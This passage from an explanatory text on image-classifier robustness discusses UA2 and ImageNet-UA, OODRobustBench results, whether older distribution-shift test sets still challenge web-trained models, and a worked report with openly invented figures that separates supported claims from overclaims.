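Across all the models, UA2 correlates with robustness to ℓp attacks, but the two can come apart. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, gets nothing right under PGD yet has almost twice the UA2 of the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The best score belongs to DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a very large set of images without labels and without adversarial training. (Its accuracy under PGD is uncertain, as another table in the paper puts it at 27.7%.)

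Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 adversarial training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training. For the two ResNet-50s above, however, the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, where the ℓ2-trained network scored 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the training data included a very large set of generated images; ℓ2 training scored 51.2% and ℓ∞ training 51.5%.

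Combining adversarial training with other methods looks more promising. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training at 4/255 gave a UA2 of 37.3%, and PixMix, an image augmentation method, gave 15.0%. Using both gave 45.1%, with slightly higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone.

Results under these attacks also depend on whether the attacker optimises the change. When Kaufmann and colleagues left the controls unoptimised, the models' results tracked their results on ImageNet-C, but after optimisation the pattern looked more like that of ℓp attacks. A classifier that copes with randomly placed snow may therefore fail when an attacker adjusts the flakes. Running all eight ImageNet-UA attacks takes somewhat more computation than eight ordinary PGD runs.

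### Attacking images that have already shifted

Li and colleagues evaluated 706 models for the 2024 version of *OODRobustBench*, which attacks images from shifted datasets. They trained most of the models themselves and took the other 187 from RobustBench or other published work.

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: four natural ones for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet and 15 types of corruption. Each model is tested on the four natural shifts for its dataset and on every corruption at five severities, which takes 79 attacks on shifted images, plus one on the original test set. AutoAttack would be too slow for this, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack that gives similar results about 32 times faster.

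They also ran six attacks unlike those used in training, this time on the original images. Two were ℓp attacks with a larger ε or a different norm. Of the others, ReColor changes colours, StAdv warps the image, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a learned measure of visual similarity. The table shows the average drop in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, for each kind of test.

| Models trained against | Shifted images | New attacks |
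|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 |

Accuracy under attack fell much more than average on some shifts. For the CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, it fell by 30 percentage points in fog, 32 with altered contrast and 38 on CIFAR-10-R, a set of renditions.

For most dataset shifts, accuracy under attack on the original images linearly predicts accuracy under attack on the shifted images, explaining more than 90% of the variation. Li and colleagues point out that more robust models lose more percentage points of this accuracy under a shift. The top CIFAR-10 model lost 26 points, while a model trained with a fast one-step method lost 18. But the top model kept a larger share of its original robustness (63% versus 58%), so its larger loss doesn't mean that its robustness transfers less well.

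The line fits less well for noise, fog, contrast, CIFAR-10-R and ImageNet-A, and the fit worsens when the weaker models are left out. One defence, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd to 57th when the ranking included distribution shifts and new attacks. Robustness to ℓp attacks was also a poor predictor of robustness to PPGD, LPA and StAdv, although it did predict robustness to ReColor and to other ℓp attacks. A team that cares about warped images therefore has to test on them directly.

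Extending the lines gives a rough ceiling for current methods. A model with perfect accuracy under attack on the original test set would reach only about 66% on shifted images for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 71% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks and 43% for ImageNet. These figures deserve little weight because such a model is far beyond the range of the data. The data better support the shallow slopes. On ImageNet, for example, ten extra points of robustness on ordinary images bring only about one extra point in fog.

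This trend links robustness on the original images to robustness on the shifted ones, so it doesn't show that attacks predict accuracy on unattacked natural images. Li and colleagues tested that too, by fitting lines from accuracy under attack on the original images to accuracy without an attack on the shifted ones. They found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. The OODRobustBench website notes that accuracy and robustness usually move in opposite directions, so the robustness trend doesn't simply follow from the known trend in accuracy.

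### Whether the older test sets are still hard

ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and similar test sets were released when most classifiers learned from ImageNet alone. Models trained on billions of web images have since closed much of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these test sets. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large pretrained networks by freezing each one and training a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labels. One competing network, PEcore, was trained with weak supervision, meaning labels or text that nobody has carefully checked.

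| Test set | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | PEcore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 87.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 79.5% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| ObjectNet | 66.4% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 81.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 86.9% | 89.0% |

PEcore's score on ImageNet-A is close to the estimated human accuracy of roughly 90%, so that set has little room left to separate the best models, while ObjectNet has more. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports that accuracy originally dropped by 40 to 45 points from ImageNet to ObjectNet. DINOv3's accuracy drops by about 9. DINOv3 still loses seven points on ImageNetV2, the mildest shift.

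A high score on a distribution-shift test can mean that a model generalises well or that it trained on similar images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested which explanation holds for drawings and other renditions. They built a classifier to tell photographs from renditions and used it to extract 57 million photographs from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. They then trained one CLIP model only on those photographs and another on a random LAION sample of the same size.

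On test sets cleaned of images from the wrong category, the photograph-only model averaged 17.8% accuracy on renditions, against 39.6% for the other model. On natural photographs, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the photograph-only model did slightly better, with 39.7% against 37.0%. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8%. For a model like CLIP, then, accuracy on ImageNet-R partly depends on how many renditions were in the training data, a problem the natural photograph sets don't have.

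Corruption tests have become outdated in a similar way. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found web images with noise, blur and compression similar to those in ImageNet-C. They replaced these corruptions with six artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. One large model scored 99.8% on the undistorted images, which fall into 16 broad classes, but 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. After fine-tuning on the distortions, it scored 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted images still contained enough information to classify.

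The difficulty of LAION-C is weaker evidence that its images are unfamiliar, because the researchers made the strongest distortions severe enough to reduce either people or a standard transformer to chance accuracy. However, they also compared the images separately using CLIP's internal features, and LAION-C was farther from LAION's images than ImageNet-C was. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most distortions.

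Newer test sets can still reveal weaknesses in models that do well on the old ones. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests whether models recognise objects without their usual neighbours. With a linear classifier on frozen features, the gap between typical and unusual settings was 19.3 points for the first DINO model, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. DINOv3 had the widest gap even though it outscored DINOv2 on every row of the table above. Training the linear classifier on pictures with objects pasted into them cut DINOv3's gap to between 6.0 and 9.2 points.

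Researchers still use the older sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) treats ImageNet-R and a set of sketches as out-of-distribution for CLIP, which is doubtful given the LAION experiments. These sets are still reasonable for a network trained only on ImageNet. For a network trained on web data, it is safer to use photographs that were taken after its training data was collected and never posted online.

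### A worked report

Suppose a team wants to recognise objects in photographs from customers' phones. It has a standard network trained on ImageNet and a second version trained adversarially at 4/255. The team has checked that its attacks work properly. All the figures here are invented.

| Test | Settings | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images | 80% | 72% |
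| Random noise, average | ±4/255 on every pixel value, 5,000 images | 79% | 72% |
| Random noise, no errors in 300 draws | Same noise and images | 74% | 70% |
| AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 4/255, same images | 0% | 46% |
| ImageNet-UA | Eight attacks, middle strength, average | 4% | 17% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | Average of five severities | 46% | 52% |
| ImageNet-C, fog | Average of five severities | 61% | 35% |
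| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 images | 68% | 59% |
| Customers' photographs | 2,000 newly labelled images | 71% | 63% |

On ImageNetV2, adversarial training has a relative robustness (τ) of −9 points. If standard models with 72% clean accuracy usually score 59.5% on this test set, the adversarially trained network's effective robustness (ρ) is −0.5 points, which is within sampling error. So the network does about as well on new photographs as its lower clean accuracy predicts.

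On the customers' photographs, only the standard network is right on 300 images and only the adversarially trained one on 140. The difference is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 2. These results support the following sentence:

> Adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack (ℓ∞, 4/255) from 0% to 46% and also raised it under Gaussian noise, but lowered it by 26 points in fog and by 8 points on our customers' photographs.

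They don't support this one:

> The adversarially trained network is 46% accurate under attack, so it is more robust to distribution shift and will classify photographs from new customers more accurately.

The overclaim applies a result from the AutoAttack row to customers' photographs, where the team measured the opposite. If nobody has a reason to attack the system, the standard network is the better choice, and for 74% of images it classifies all 300 noisy copies correctly. If attacks are likely, the team needs to do more testing before claiming that the second network resists them, starting with an attack that accounts for the resizing and compression its app applies to every upload.
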